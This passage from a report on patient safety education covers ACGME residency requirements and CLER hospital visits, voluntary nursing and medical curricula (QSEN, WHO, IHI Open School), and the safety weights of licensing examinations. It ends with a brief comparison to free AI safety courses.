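Safety comes mainly under two competencies: practice-based learning and improvement, which covers how residents examine and improve their own care, and systems-based practice, which covers how they work within the hospital around them. If a resident prescribed penicillin to an allergic patient because the hospital's software shows allergies on a separate screen, they would review their own prescribing habits under the first competency, and report the software and help get it changed under the second. A resident who learned only the first might become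 more careful, but the next resident would still use the same software.

### From a competency to a rating

"Systems-based practice" is too broad to enforce, so ACGME spells out what it involves. Its Common Program Requirements, which apply to residencies in all specialties, require residents to be able to help identify system errors and carry out solutions. Under a separate section on what the hospital and the program must provide, residents must know how to report a safety event at their hospital, must receive summaries of its safety reports, and must join members of other professions in real or simulated safety activities, such as root cause analyses. These requirements are much more specific than ABET's hazards clause for chemical engineering.

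Each program then rates its residents on the Milestones. A committee of at least three faculty members does this twice a year. Most specialties use nearly the same five levels for patient safety, which run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the resident does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Knows the common types of safety event and how to report one |
| 2 | Identifies the system factors behind events and reports them |
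| 3 | Takes part in analyzing an event and in telling the patient or family about it |
| 4 | Conducts the analysis, suggests how to prevent a repeat, and tells the patient or family |
| 5 | Leads others in changing the system to prevent events |

At levels 2 to 4 the event can be simulated, so a resident can reach level 4 without investigating a real one. Level 4 is a goal for graduation but not a requirement, because the program director decides whether a resident is ready to practice alone. ACGME uses past national ratings to estimate how likely a resident is to miss level 4, so that programs can intervene early.

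Each program's own faculty assign the ratings, and programs may apply the scale differently. In a 2025 article that ACGME summarizes, Stanley Hamstra and Kenji Yamazaki treat these differences as a source of error because they can make a resident's ratings too high or too low. ACGME has also publicized a study linking higher ratings to better patient experience. That suggests the ratings measure something real, although patients can have a good experience even when their care is unsafe.

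A program that breaks a requirement may receive a citation from the ACGME committee for its specialty. Serious or repeated failures can lead to a warning, then probation, then loss of accreditation. Few programs could survive that, because Medicare's payments for training residents depend on accreditation, and graduates usually need to have trained in an accredited program to seek board certification.

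That threat is severe but usually remote. Each year ACGME randomly picks about 1% to 2% of programs in good standing for a visit. At that rate a program would go 50 to 100 years on average between random visits, though ACGME also surveys residents every year and visits programs for other reasons. ACGME checks that programs submit their safety ratings but doesn't penalize them for low ratings alone, since that would tempt them to inflate the numbers.

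A program can therefore fall well short of the requirement. *Rapid Root Cause Analysis* describes a condensed training exercise at one obstetrics and gynecology residency, attended by 14 residents, or 64% of the program. None of them had ever taken part in a real or simulated root cause analysis, although more than a quarter were in their fourth and final year. None got a perfect score on a quiz about the subject before the exercise, and 10 did afterward. Even a small exercise like this could have started to meet the requirement.

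### How a CLER visit worked

The hospital visits, known as CLER, examined the workplace. According to *CLER National Report of Findings 2025* (Koh, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an institution that ACGME contacted had to accept the visit, and the hospital's chief executive had to attend the first and last meetings with the official in charge of residency training. But the findings were feedback for the hospital's leaders, and a bad report did not count against the hospital's accreditation.

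ACGME gave as little as ten working days' notice so that hospitals had less time to prepare. Two to four visitors came for two or three days. They met the executives first, then the people in charge of patient safety, and later held separate sessions with residents, faculty and program directors. Chief residents could not attend, and the residents who did were elected by their colleagues. These residents answered 36 multiple-choice questions on anonymous keypads and discussed 18 open ones. The visitors asked whether residents had experienced a safety event, whether they had reported it, what they had heard back, and whether they had joined an investigation. They also asked about subjects such as fatigue and supervision.

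Between meetings the visitors walked around the wards and stopped residents, nurses, pharmacists and social workers to ask about the same subjects, which let them check what people had said in the meetings. The check wasn't fully independent, because the hospital's training official chose the residents who guided the visitors. Before leaving, the visitors told the chief executive what they had found, and a written report followed six to eight weeks later.

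The lack of a penalty probably made the answers more honest, because a resident could tell a CLER visitor that the hospital ignored safety reports without putting their own training program at risk, as telling an accreditor might. It also meant that a hospital could listen to the visitors and change nothing.

### What residents reported over four cycles

ACGME visited hospitals in four cycles. The last ran from June 2022 to March 2025 and covered 181 of 791 institutions, where visitors held group sessions with 4,188 residents and fellows. To measure change, Koh and colleagues followed 96 sites through all four cycles. Most other first-cycle sites dropped out because ACGME visited only a random sample of institutions in the fourth cycle, so the 96 should be fairly typical. The table gives the percentage of residents and fellows at the median site.

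| Residents and fellows who | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced an adverse event, near miss or unsafe condition | 64.0% | 71.6% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Had personally reported it, if they had experienced one | 48.2% | 53.5% | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| Had reported a near miss | 18.3% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| Had received feedback on a report | 50.0% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
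| Had joined an investigation with other professions (third year and above) | 40.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 61.1% |

The last row shows by far the largest improvement, but what visitors heard on the wards casts doubt on it. Many residents there said they had never taken part in such an investigation. Those who had generally did not describe one that analyzed the system, led to an action plan and checked whether the plan worked. In the meetings, many residents and program directors counted conferences where doctors discussed a case without nurses or pharmacists as investigations.

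Elected representatives may also be more involved in safety than their colleagues, but this was equally true in earlier cycles, so it can't explain the rise. The switch to video for most group meetings in the fourth cycle might have affected the answers, but no other measure jumped in the same way. Some of the increase is probably real, but 61% is probably well above the share of residents who have helped with a full investigation, especially since most hospitals have far more residents than formal investigations in a year.

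Feedback to staff who reported safety problems got worse. A resident who reports a faulty infusion pump and hears nothing back has little reason to report the next one. Residents and nurses across the sites told visitors that they wanted to know what had changed. Koh and colleagues write that hospitals' safety work had been slow to recover from the pandemic, which may explain part of the decline, but feedback had already declined in the third cycle, before the pandemic.

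Near misses are errors or hazards that someone catches before they hurt a patient. They are valuable for teaching because a hospital may have hundreds or thousands a year to study without anyone having been harmed. After 12 years of hospital visits, residents were hardly more likely to report near misses than at the start.

Hospitals made much more progress on record-keeping. The share of sites that tracked how many safety reports their residents submitted rose from 30.9% in the first cycle to 79.0% in the second and 90.1% in the fourth. A hospital can start tracking by changing its reporting software, but replying to each report takes staff time every week.

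Quality improvement projects, which are part of practice-based learning, had a similar weakness. By the fourth cycle of visits, about three-quarters of residents beyond their first year had done one. But at 84% of sites, few of the projects included every step of an improvement cycle, which are trying a change, measuring its effect and adjusting it.

All the figures in the table come from residents' own accounts, and there is no comparison group because ACGME visited institutions throughout the country from the start. Koh and colleagues say that the findings don't establish cause and effect. For the fourth cycle, however, ACGME chose 181 institutions at random. Comparing later safety reporting at those institutions with reporting at the roughly 600 not selected would be a much stronger test of whether another visit makes a difference.

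Counting reports would also be better than asking people whether they filed one. *Improving Resident Physician Participation in Reporting Patient Safety and Quality Concerns* counted them at an institution with 122 residents. In 2020–21, 24 residents submitted 29 reports. The institution then ran a project to increase reporting, which included requiring every first-year resident to file at least one report a year. In 2022–23, 75 residents submitted 136 reports. The number of first-year residents who reported rose from 10 to 38 out of 39, as expected given the rule, but the number of more senior residents who reported also rose, from 14 to 37. Some of the reports led the institution to fix significant problems, so residents weren't filing them just to satisfy the rule. Before-and-after figures from one institution can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the rest of the project,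 but the increase is far larger than any in CLER's reporting figures.

### How expectations became requirements

ACGME published what it hoped to see in hospitals as the *CLER Pathways to Excellence*. In Version 3.0, Ritenour and Weiss call its contents "expectations rather than requirements". The committee that oversaw CLER reviewed the results of the visits and could recommend changes to the accreditation rules. When ACGME made an expectation binding, the committee removed it from the next edition and replaced it with a new one. ACGME could therefore see how hospitals handled an expectation before making accreditation depend on it.

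Event analysis seems to have followed this route. CLER visitors had asked residents about it since 2012, and in 2017 ACGME added to its common rules a requirement that residents take part in real or simulated safety activities. Visits alone achieved little at first. Schumacher and Frohna (2016), in *Patient safety and quality improvement*, noted that the first reviews found much still to do to involve trainees meaningfully, and argued that residents with only a peripheral role in safety work don't get the experience they need to learn from it.

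The share of residents who reported joining an investigation did not rise between the first and second cycles, most of which came before the rule. It rose in the fourth cycle, which began five years after the rule. The rule may have done more than the visits to increase participation, though it took a long time to show any effect. Or it may mainly have taught residents to describe their case conferences as investigations.

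Some hospitals treated the expectations as binding anyway. Valley Children's Hospital in California ran a campaign to get its pediatric residents to report more safety events, which included making the hospital's leaders more aware of CLER. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* refers to "CLER requirements", although CLER required only the visit itself. An accreditor's interest in a subject may be enough to get some hospitals to act, even when the accreditor promises not to punish them.

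### What the visits added to the rules

The visits' clearest achievement was showing how differently leaders and residents saw the same hospital. In the fourth cycle, safety leaders at 94% of sites said that residents took part in analyzing events they had been involved in, and about 92% of faculty agreed that these analyses consistently led to lasting improvements in care. But only 42% of residents knew the results of any analysis, so a reviewer who only read the hospital's policies and talked to its faculty would have overestimated how much residents were learning from them.

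CLER also brought the problem to the hospital's chief executive, who could fix it. A program director can add a lecture on root cause analysis but can't make the hospital's safety office answer reports or invite residents to its investigations. The chief executive can do both, and had to attend when the visitors presented their findings. The results suggest that this worked for easy administrative changes but much less well for anything that needed continuing effort. Koh and colleagues found that even in the final cycle, executives had not made involving residents in event analysis a priority.

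A syllabus rule would have done no better on feedback or near misses, since neither depends much on the syllabus. To change them, an accreditor would probably have needed both the visits, to find out what was happening, and a binding rule about what the hospital must do. ACGME was moving in that direction. According to *ACGME Institutional Requirements Major Changes Summary* (2024), a consultancy's guide to a proposed revision, ACGME drew on CLER's findings to propose new duties for each institution's main clinical site, including procedures for safety events and for responding to harm.

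### How CLER ended

ACGME closed CLER in the fall of 2025 and gave no reason in its announcements. The decision seems to have come late. In October 2024 Ritenour and Weiss were still planning a fifth version of the visits for 2025, and in July 2025 ACGME was asking institutions which weeks to avoid when scheduling them.

Money and workload are the most likely explanation. Debra Weinstein became ACGME's president at the start of 2025. In *Letter to the Community from ACGME President and CEO*, Weinstein (2025) promised to hold fees flat for 2026 despite rising costs, to make "tough choices", and to reduce the administrative burden on programs. The letter doesn't mention CLER, but sending teams to hospitals for days at a time is expensive, and hosting them takes a lot of staff time. ACGME (2024) had also announced the departure of Kevin Weiss, the officer responsible for CLER and its most senior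 advocate.

Politics may have contributed. The 2024 edition of the *Pathways* made diversity, equity and inclusion one of CLER's six subjects, and in September 2025 ACGME withdrew its accreditation requirements on diversity to comply with federal directives. But ACGME could have dropped that subject and kept the visits, so politics seems a weaker explanation.

ACGME did not announce a successor to CLER. Its requirements on reporting and event analysis remain in force, and it has been revising its rules for programs and institutions. The 2024 proposal on main clinical sites probably did not take effect as written, because ACGME surveyed institutions again in 2025 and then published another draft (ACGME, 2026). Accreditation visits continue, but they check whether programs comply with the requirements, so residents who speak frankly to the visitors could again put their program's accreditation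 at risk.

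## Voluntary curricula in nursing and medicine

ACGME can withdraw a residency's accreditation, but several widely used patient safety curricula came from groups with no power over the programs they hoped to change. A group of US nursing leaders defined what nursing students should learn about safety, WHO wrote a curriculum guide for universities worldwide, and a US nonprofit put free courses online. Schools were free to use, change or ignore this material.

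### QSEN and its six competencies

Quality and Safety Education for Nurses (QSEN) began in October 2005 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to QSEN's *Press Release* (2005), the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large US health philanthropy, gave the university's nursing school $590,000 for the project. Linda Cronenwett, the school's dean, led a panel of 17 nursing leaders. In the first 18 months, the panel had to decide what students should master before becoming licensed nurses.

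The panel adapted five competencies that the Institute of Medicine had proposed for all health professions in 2003, and made safety a sixth:

- patient-centered care
- teamwork and collaboration
- evidence-based practice
- quality improvement
- safety
- informatics, meaning the use of information technology in care

For each competency, the panel listed the knowledge, skills and attitudes a student should have. Texas State University's *QSEN*, a chapter in an open nursing textbook, explains that nursing education had traditionally covered knowledge and skills but not attitudes. QSEN defines the safety competency as minimizing the risk of harm to patients and staff, through both effective systems and individual performance. The table summarizes this competency.

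| Knowledge | Skills | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors, safe design, and common unsafe practices such as workarounds. Benefits and limits of technology such as barcodes and alarms. Ways to rely less on memory | Use technology and standard procedures that support safety. Reduce the risk of harm to oneself and others. Use checklists and similar aids | Value standardization. Appreciate the mental and physical limits of human performance |
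| Types of error and hazard. What creates a safety culture, such as open communication and error reporting | Tell patients, families and colleagues about hazards and errors. Report errors and near misses | Value one's own role in preventing errors |
| How to find the causes of an error and decide who is accountable, for example with root cause analysis | Help to analyze errors and improve the system. Look for causes instead of blaming people | Value having patients, families and colleagues watch for mistakes, including one's own |
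| National safety resources, initiatives and regulations | Use those resources to learn and to draw attention to safety at work | Value the link between national campaigns and local practice |

Suppose a medicine's barcode won't scan, and a student sees a nurse type in the number by hand. The student needs knowledge to recognize that this workaround defeats the check, and skill to report the faulty label so that someone fixes it. The student also needs the attitude that scanning is worth the trouble on a busy shift. An instructor can test the knowledge in a written exam and the skill in a simulated ward. Attitudes are harder to grade because students can usually tell which answer the instructor wants.

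The detailed lists mattered more than the six headings. The QSEN team surveyed the leaders of 195 nursing programs, giving them only the short definitions. The leaders generally replied that their curricula already included the content and that they were satisfied with what students learned. Nursing faculty who saw the detailed lists were much less confident that they taught the material. A program can easily claim to teach "safety", just as a chemical engineering department can easily claim to cover "hazards", but it is harder to claim that every student has practiced reporting a near miss.

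### How QSEN reached accreditation

In the project's second phase, 15 nursing schools tried ways to teach the competencies. Because these schools had volunteered, their experience could show what was possible but not what an uninterested school would do. The team also sought support from the rest of the profession. According to QSEN (2009), 17 representatives from 11 organizations for advanced practice nurses helped write a version for graduate degrees. Those organizations could then recommend the competencies to their members as partly their own work.

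The most important partner was the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN), which represents nursing schools. AACN's *Pre-Licensure QSEN Faculty Development Workshops* describes a national effort, led jointly by AACN and the foundation, to help faculty teach quality and safety. AACN also publishes the *Essentials*, a list of what nursing degrees should cover. Its 2008 edition for bachelor's degrees included patient safety, and the 2021 edition made quality and safety one of ten domains.

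AACN could not force a school to follow the *Essentials* either, but the Commission on Collegiate Nursing Education, an accreditor that AACN set up, expects the degrees it accredits to reflect them. What accredited programs now have to teach therefore overlaps heavily with QSEN's material, which began as a foundation-funded proposal. Programs don't have to use QSEN's own lists. AACN might also have added safety without QSEN, since the Institute of Medicine had already urged the health professions to teach similar competencies. QSEN probably contributed by giving AACN detailed material that nursing leaders had already discussed and schools had already tried.

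There is much less evidence about what happens in classrooms. The UNC School of Nursing's *Quality Safety and Education for Nurses Initiative Celebrates 10 Years* describes "impressive inroads", but the school founded the project and has an interest in its success. Tsimtsiou and colleagues mention a 2023 review that found only ten articles on the use of QSEN competencies in US graduate nursing programs. Many more programs may use the competencies without publishing anything about them.

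### The WHO curriculum guide

WHO published its *Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* for medical schools in 2009. A multi-professional edition followed in 2011, with dentistry, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy added. Both contain 11 topics:

1. What patient safety is
2. Human factors, or how design and working conditions affect performance
3. Systems and complexity
4. Teamwork
5. Learning from errors
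6. Managing clinical risk
7. Quality improvement methods
8. Engaging patients and carers
9. Infection prevention and control
10. Safety in invasive procedures
11. Medication safety

The guide includes sample lectures and assessment tools, so an instructor can start without writing a course. WHO advises schools to teach safety throughout the degree instead of in a separate module, according to *Integration of patient safety into educational curricula and continuing professional training* (Eloranta, Ketola and Ikonen, 2026). For example, a lesson on giving injections can include checking the patient's identity and allergies. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require the school to drop another course.

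The disadvantage is that nobody may be responsible for checking that the courses together cover the whole subject. Aldardeir and colleagues describe an analysis of medical curricula in Brazil that found "fragmented" teaching and none of the WHO topics covered completely. In Spain, course outlines for 2023–24 from 38 medical schools showed that 82% of the schools covered at least one of the 11 topics, but only one covered as many as seven. Course outlines can leave out material that instructors teach, but a student at a typical Spanish school is probably taught only part of the guide. Chemical engineering departments that taught process safety only within other courses had a similar weakness.

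### How many countries teach patient safety

WHO's *Global patient safety report 2024* (2024) concludes that only about a fifth of countries have put patient safety into undergraduate and postgraduate training. This is a strict measure that counts only countries that teach safety in every health profession, so a country that teaches it to doctors and nurses but not to dentists would not qualify. The figures come from a survey that 108 governments had answered by May 2023, according to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*. The last column of the table converts the percentages to numbers of countries, assuming that all 108 answered every question.

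| | Share | Approximate number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in undergraduate degrees for all health professions | 20% | 22 |
| Safety in undergraduate degrees for at least one profession, but not all | 53% | 57 |
| Safety in all relevant postgraduate training | 23% | 25 |
| Has adopted or adapted the WHO guide | 17% | 18 |
| Adoption of the guide under way | 45% | 49 |

Of the countries that replied, 73% teach patient safety in at least one undergraduate health degree, and 67% include it in nursing education, more than for any other profession. But WHO has 194 member states, and those that did not reply may well be doing less. If none of them taught safety to every health profession, about 11% of all member states would do so.

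The answers came from an official responsible for patient safety in each country, who may not know what individual universities teach. "Adopted or adapted" can also describe very different levels of use. Iran has translated the guide but not yet added it to its health degrees, while Singapore has based its national outcomes for medical graduates on it.

WHO lists Sweden among the countries using the guide and reports that it has "adapted" it. Unbeck, Dahlgren and colleagues, who helped to write the Swedish framework, give a different account in *Development of national competence areas and competence goals for patient safety* (2026). When Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare had the guide evaluated, the reviewers found it a valuable inspiration but wanted newer safety science and something suited to Swedish health care. Sweden then wrote its own 15 competence areas with 113 goals.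 This may be a better result than copying the guide, but a count of countries using the guide doesn't show which of the two a country did.

WHO also found that 65% of the countries with full safety curricula at both undergraduate and postgraduate level had adopted the guide, and suggests that using it makes such curricula easier to introduce. That may be true, but the 65% represents about 14 countries or fewer, because at most 22 can have had full curricula at both levels. A government that takes patient safety seriously is also more likely both to adopt the guide and to change its degrees. Most early adopters were high-income or upper-middle-income countries, even though free teaching materials should be most useful to poorer ones, so money for the materials was probably not the main obstacle.

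WHO was still helping countries put the guide into practice 13 years after the multi-professional edition. WHO (2024) describes a four-day mission to Riyadh in May 2024 to help Saudi universities use the guide in undergraduate degrees. Parts of it were out of date by then. Eloranta and colleagues suggest that an update could cover digital health care and artificial intelligence, which newer national frameworks have started to address.

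### Free courses from the IHI Open School

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts, launched the IHI Open School on September 15, 2008, offering free online courses directly to students in the health professions. According to IHI Open School (2010), IHI's staff were fairly confident that students would be interested but did not know whether faculty would accept the idea.

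O'Reilly (2009) reported that 12,000 students had registered with the Open School within about eight months, and that about 4,000 medical students were taking classes. The school also had student-led chapters at 122 schools in 12 countries, which gave students who cared about safety a way to meet and try improvement projects in local clinics. But O'Reilly pointed out that medical schools themselves were not providing the training, so students who hadn't heard of the Open School or were too busy for it missed its training.

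Some faculty then began using the courses in their own teaching. In Relias Media's *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers*, an IHI staff member called this probably the most interesting development, since the program was aimed at students. According to *Interprofessional Team Performance in Pediatric Settings*, one medical college later assigned the modules during students' hospital rotations as part of its own effort to teach how health systems work.

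The best data on formal use of IHI modules come from Tsimtsiou and colleagues, who reviewed 74 curricula in quality improvement and patient safety published between January 2020 and April 2024. Eleven of them (15%) used the modules. The share among all programs may differ, because the review covered only curricula published in English and excluded those solely for undergraduates, who were the Open School's original audience.

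IHI's Basic Certificate in Quality and Safety requires 13 courses. IHI's *Introducing a New Group Subscription for Institutions of Higher Learning* lists five on quality improvement and five on patient safety, including how errors cause harm and how to respond when they do. The other three introduce population health, leadership and patient-centered care. IHI counts more than 9 million courses completed since 2008. That would be about 700,000 people if everyone had earned the certificate, but the actual number of learners is probably higher because many take only a few courses.

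As with AIChE's SAChE certificates, completing a course is weak evidence of what someone has learned, but some programs rely on it. *Science of quality improvement* describes a hospital program in Qatar that requires residents to complete six IHI modules within two years and counts completion as an objective measure of whether they understand quality improvement. A resident could pass a module on responding to adverse events without ever having told a patient about a mistake. The program also involves residents in real improvement projects, which are probably better evidence of what they can do.

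The free accounts ended on May 1, 2025. IHI (2026) explains that rising technology costs had made them hard to sustain after 17 years. Universities and residencies can now buy the 13 certificate courses for $25 per user a year. A medical school with 600 students would pay $15,000 a year to enroll them all, which is a small part of its budget but has to be requested every year.

IHI also advised students to ask their instructor to buy a subscription if their university required the courses but had not yet paid. Some universities had evidently made the courses part of a degree while relying on individual free accounts. An instructor who could no longer get the courses free had to find money, write a replacement or drop the assignment. On the other hand, having paying customers may keep the courses up to date. IHI revised many of them in 2025, whereas WHO's free guide dates from 2011.

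### How many medical schools teach patient safety

In two surveys, professors who run internal medicine rotations at US and Canadian medical schools reported whether their school had a patient safety curriculum. The first survey, described in *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools* (Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2009), received 83 replies from 110 schools in 2006, and 25% of respondents reported an explicit curriculum. In the second, described in *A national assessment on patient safety curricula in undergraduate medical education* (Jain, Aiyer and colleagues, 2020), 45.6% of respondents reported one in 2012.

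Aldardeir and colleagues put the 2006 figure at 12%, but this appears to be a mistake, since the papers on both surveys give 25%. The share therefore nearly doubled in six years instead of nearly quadrupling. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though different schools may have replied each time. The 2012 percentage is based on about 90 answers, because not all 99 respondents answered the question.

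Other surveys produced very different numbers because their questions were different. American Medical News (2010) reported that two-thirds of 126 medical schools included patient safety in at least one required course in 2007–08, though a single lecture could qualify. The same article cited the 25% from 2006 as the share of schools with a "well-designed" curriculum, but the professors had reported only that a curriculum existed. In 2012, Jain and colleagues found that only 20% of respondents were satisfied with their students' competence in safety at the end of the rotation.

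There doesn't seem to be a newer figure that is directly comparable. The Association of American Medical Colleges has since published its own list of safety competencies in 2019 and a second version, *Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, in 2024. The American Medical Association has studied health systems science, a broader subject that includes quality improvement. US medical schools have made progress in teaching it but still face barriers, according to Musick's *Challenges and Barriers to Integrating Health Systems Science in Medical School Curricula*. Most schools probably now teach something about patient safety, but it is unclear how many have a planned curriculum.

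### What made voluntary material last

Voluntary material seems to have stayed in use mainly because of later rules. It became hard for nursing schools to drop QSEN's subject matter once an accreditor expected it. In medicine, ACGME's competencies gave residencies a reason to look for ready-made courses. IHI's *Course Catalog* advertises the Open School to them as an "out-of-the-box solution" for meeting ACGME's criteria on practice-based learning. The catalog is marketing, but the pitch suggests that programs are looking for ways to comply.

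The published curricula fit this explanation. Of the 74 that Tsimtsiou and colleagues found, 58 came from the United States, and 43 were for residents or fellows. The reviewers think the large US share may reflect the requirements of ACGME and the specialty boards. But they searched only for articles in English, and US teaching hospitals expect their staff to publish, so the true gap between the US and other countries is probably smaller.

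Most countries had no comparable rule requiring universities to teach WHO's guide. Where governments or national bodies did require some of its content, as in Singapore and Switzerland, universities have to teach that content even if their staff have never read the guide.

Local staff may matter more than rules at the start. In 2006, 72% of the professors in the medical school survey agreed that students should learn about patient safety, nearly three times as many as had a curriculum. Persuading professors was therefore not the main problem. In 2012, 78% cited lack of faculty time as a barrier, 65% a shortage of trained faculty, and only 38% the lack of a mandate from the dean's office. A mandate could help indirectly, because a dean who must satisfy an accreditor has a reason to pay for teachers' time and training.

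In the early 2000s, the University of Missouri's medical school put a small group of people who were enthusiastic about quality improvement and teamwork between professions into key positions. About six years later it had almost 60 trained faculty, according to *A Complex Adaptive Systems Approach to Health Professions Education Transformation*, enough that the subject could survive the departure of any one of them. However, this success story comes partly from the people involved, and schools where the enthusiasts left and the teaching stopped are less likely to write about it.

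Student demand got the Open School going and brought it to the attention of faculty. Demand is less effective at keeping a subject in a degree, because a chapter loses its most experienced members every time a class graduates. The students who join also probably already care about safety.

### Free courses on AI safety

Free online courses on AI safety are in roughly the same position as the Open School in 2009. People can apply to take courses in their spare time from organizations such as BlueDot Impact, and student groups at many universities run reading groups on the subject. Motivated students can learn a lot this way, but others in the same machine learning degree may learn nothing about AI safety.

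The main difference is that the Open School began nine years after ACGME approved competencies that its courses could help residents meet. A certificate in AI safety satisfies no comparable requirement for a machine learning degree. A professor can assign an AI safety course, but the next person to teach the class can drop it without anyone objecting.

AI safety courses also depend on a few donors and go out of date much faster than lessons on handwashing or medication errors. A department that wants to use one should have a faculty member who understands the material well enough to update it, or to replace it if the free version disappears.

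## Licensing and board examinations

A licensing examination gives students a reason to study a subject even if their school neglects it. ABET's hazards clause requires departments to teach something about hazards, but an examination tests each candidate individually under supervision. Safety questions therefore look like a powerful way to change teaching, though their effect depends on how many there are and how many graduates need the license.

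### How an examination shapes a curriculum

Examiners publish an outline of what they may test, along with weights, meaning the share of questions on each topic. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards jointly sponsor the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called Steps. Most of the USMLE (2024) outline covers organ systems such as the heart and kidneys. The last section covers social sciences, including patient safety.

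Pass rates put pressure on schools. Many state nursing boards expect about 80% of a program's graduates to pass the nursing examination on their first attempt, and they can put a program on probation if it falls short. A nursing dean therefore has good reason to compare the curriculum with the examination's outline, and companies sell help with this. ATI (2026), which supplies test preparation to nursing programs, published advice for faculty on the 2026 outline even though the examination's structure, length and format had not changed.

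The pressure to teach a topic depends on its weight in the examination, because candidates pass or fail on their overall result. If safety makes up 6% of an examination, a strong student could get every safety question wrong and still pass. Better teaching that raised students' scores on those questions from 60% to 90% would raise their overall scores by only 1.8 percentage points. The same improvement on a topic with a weight of 18% would add 5.4 points.

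A licensing examination has to test what people need in the job, so examiners can't choose topics freely. NBME began a new study of doctors' work in late 2025 to keep the USMLE up to date (NBME, 2026). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the US engineering examinations, revises the one for new graduates every six to eight years, using a survey of licensed engineers and faculty. A subject that few of them consider important is unlikely to be added this way, so examinations are probably better at spreading a subject that part of the profession already accepts than at introducing a new one.

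### How much of each examination covers safety

| Examination | Usual candidates | Category that includes safety | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) | Medical students | Systems-based practice and patient safety | 5–7% |
| National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX) for registered nurses | New nursing graduates | Safety and infection control | 10–16% (2023 outline) |
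| Fundamentals of Engineering, chemical | Students close to graduation | Safety, health and environment | 5–8 of 110 questions, or about 5–7% |
| Principles and Practice of Engineering, chemical | Engineers with about four years' experience | Safety, health and environment | 4–6 of 80 questions, or about 5–8% |

The medical weight comes from USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content*. The examination has at most 318 questions, so a candidate can expect about 16 to 22 on systems-based practice and patient safety. A wider group of topics that also includes law, ethics and professionalism has a weight of 10% to 15%. The two figures overlap because examiners classify each question both by its topic and by the competency it tests. USMLE's *Supplemental Information* (2025) gave systems-based practice and patient safety a weight of 5% to 10%. The top of that range has since come down, but the number of questions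 may not have changed, because earlier examinations could already have been in the lower part.

The nursing category has a larger weight partly because it is broader, covering infection control and the protection of staff as well as patients. According to ATI, the 2026 outline renamed the category "Safety & Infection Prevention and Control" without changing its definition.

Both engineering examinations combine safety with environmental topics. For the Principles and Practice examination, NCEES (2022) lists reactivity hazards, process hazard analysis, independent protection layers and pressure relief, which are much of what T2's staff needed to know. But these topics share four to six questions with others such as emissions. Some safety questions fall under other headings, such as alarms under design, so this count somewhat understates the examination's safety content.

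### Whether schools teach what examiners test

In November 2020 the USMLE increased the number of Step 2 CK questions on patient safety, systems-based practice and ethics, according to Blueprint Prep's *Step 2 CK Exam Updates*. The two national surveys of medical schools' patient safety curricula date from 2006 and 2012, so they can't show whether schools responded. The share of schools with a curriculum rose between the two surveys. The exam may have contributed to that rise, since it had included some safety questions for years before the 2020 increase.

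Teaching can also influence examinations. The people who write USMLE questions teach at medical schools and serve on state medical boards, according to USMLE. A subject may therefore enter the examination because many schools already teach it, and a close match between the exam outline and a school's syllabus doesn't show which came first.

A recent change to the nutrition questions may eventually provide better evidence. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, pressed medical schools to teach more nutrition. Officials ultimately wanted more nutrition questions in the examinations that doctors must pass, according to the Washington Examiner's *Medical schools commit to RFK Jr. plan to boost nutrition education*. The nutrition content of all three USMLE Steps increased in June 2026. Firth (2026), in *Medical Groups Pledge to Boost Nutrition Education for Physicians*, reported a planned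 weight of 15%. The current range for Step 2 CK is 15% to 20%, about three times the weight of systems-based practice and patient safety. Medical schools now also receive their students' nutrition results, according to iatroX's *The 2026 USMLE Nutrition Update*, so a dean can see whether students are weak in the subject.

The change may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Examiners count a question about dietary advice at a routine checkup under both nutrition and human development, so nutrition questions don't have to displace other topics. Some of the 15% could be existing questions that now have a second label. USMLE also told candidates not to change how they study.

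A survey taken before the change provides a baseline for measuring schools' response. All 182 responding US and Canadian medical schools covered some nutrition, but only 17% had fully integrated it across the curriculum, according to Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. asks medical schools to boost nutrition education for doctors*. If a later survey finds a higher share, it will be hard to attribute the increase to the examination, because 53 schools had already agreed to require 40 hours of nutrition teaching or an equivalent, according to HHS's fact sheet *Secretary Kennedy and Secretary McMahon Celebrate Medical School Commitments*. Another 19 had signed by June 2026, when accreditors joined the examiners in announcing stricter requirements (HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces Historic Development in Nutrition Accreditation Standards* (2026)). An increase at schools that never signed would be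 somewhat better evidence of the examination's effect, though the accreditors' requirements could also explain it.

### What a multiple-choice question can test

Written questions can test some parts of patient safety well. For example, a candidate can read a short account of a medication error and identify the system failure that contributed to it, or choose the change most likely to prevent a repeat. Such questions test skills that a school might otherwise claim to teach but never check.

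Speaking up is much harder to test. If a question describes a surgeon about to operate on the wrong knee and asks what the resident should do, almost every candidate will choose to stop the operation. But some of them might say nothing to a real surgeon who is impatient and will soon be grading them.

Nursing examiners have tried to test judgment more realistically. The NCLEX includes three scored case studies with 18 questions in total, and candidates can earn partial credit. The exam's length varies by candidate, so the case studies make up about a quarter of the scored questions in the shortest version and 13% in the longest. Case studies are probably a better test of clinical reasoning than isolated questions. But candidates still work alone at a computer, so examiners can't see whether a candidate would notice a colleague's mistake or hand over a patient clearly.

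An examination with actors can test more, but it is expensive to run. US medical students used to take Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they interviewed and examined actors playing patients. The sponsors suspended it in 2020 because of the pandemic and abandoned it in January 2021. Even that examination did not test how candidates worked in a team, so it would not have identified the silent resident.

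### Keeping specialty certification

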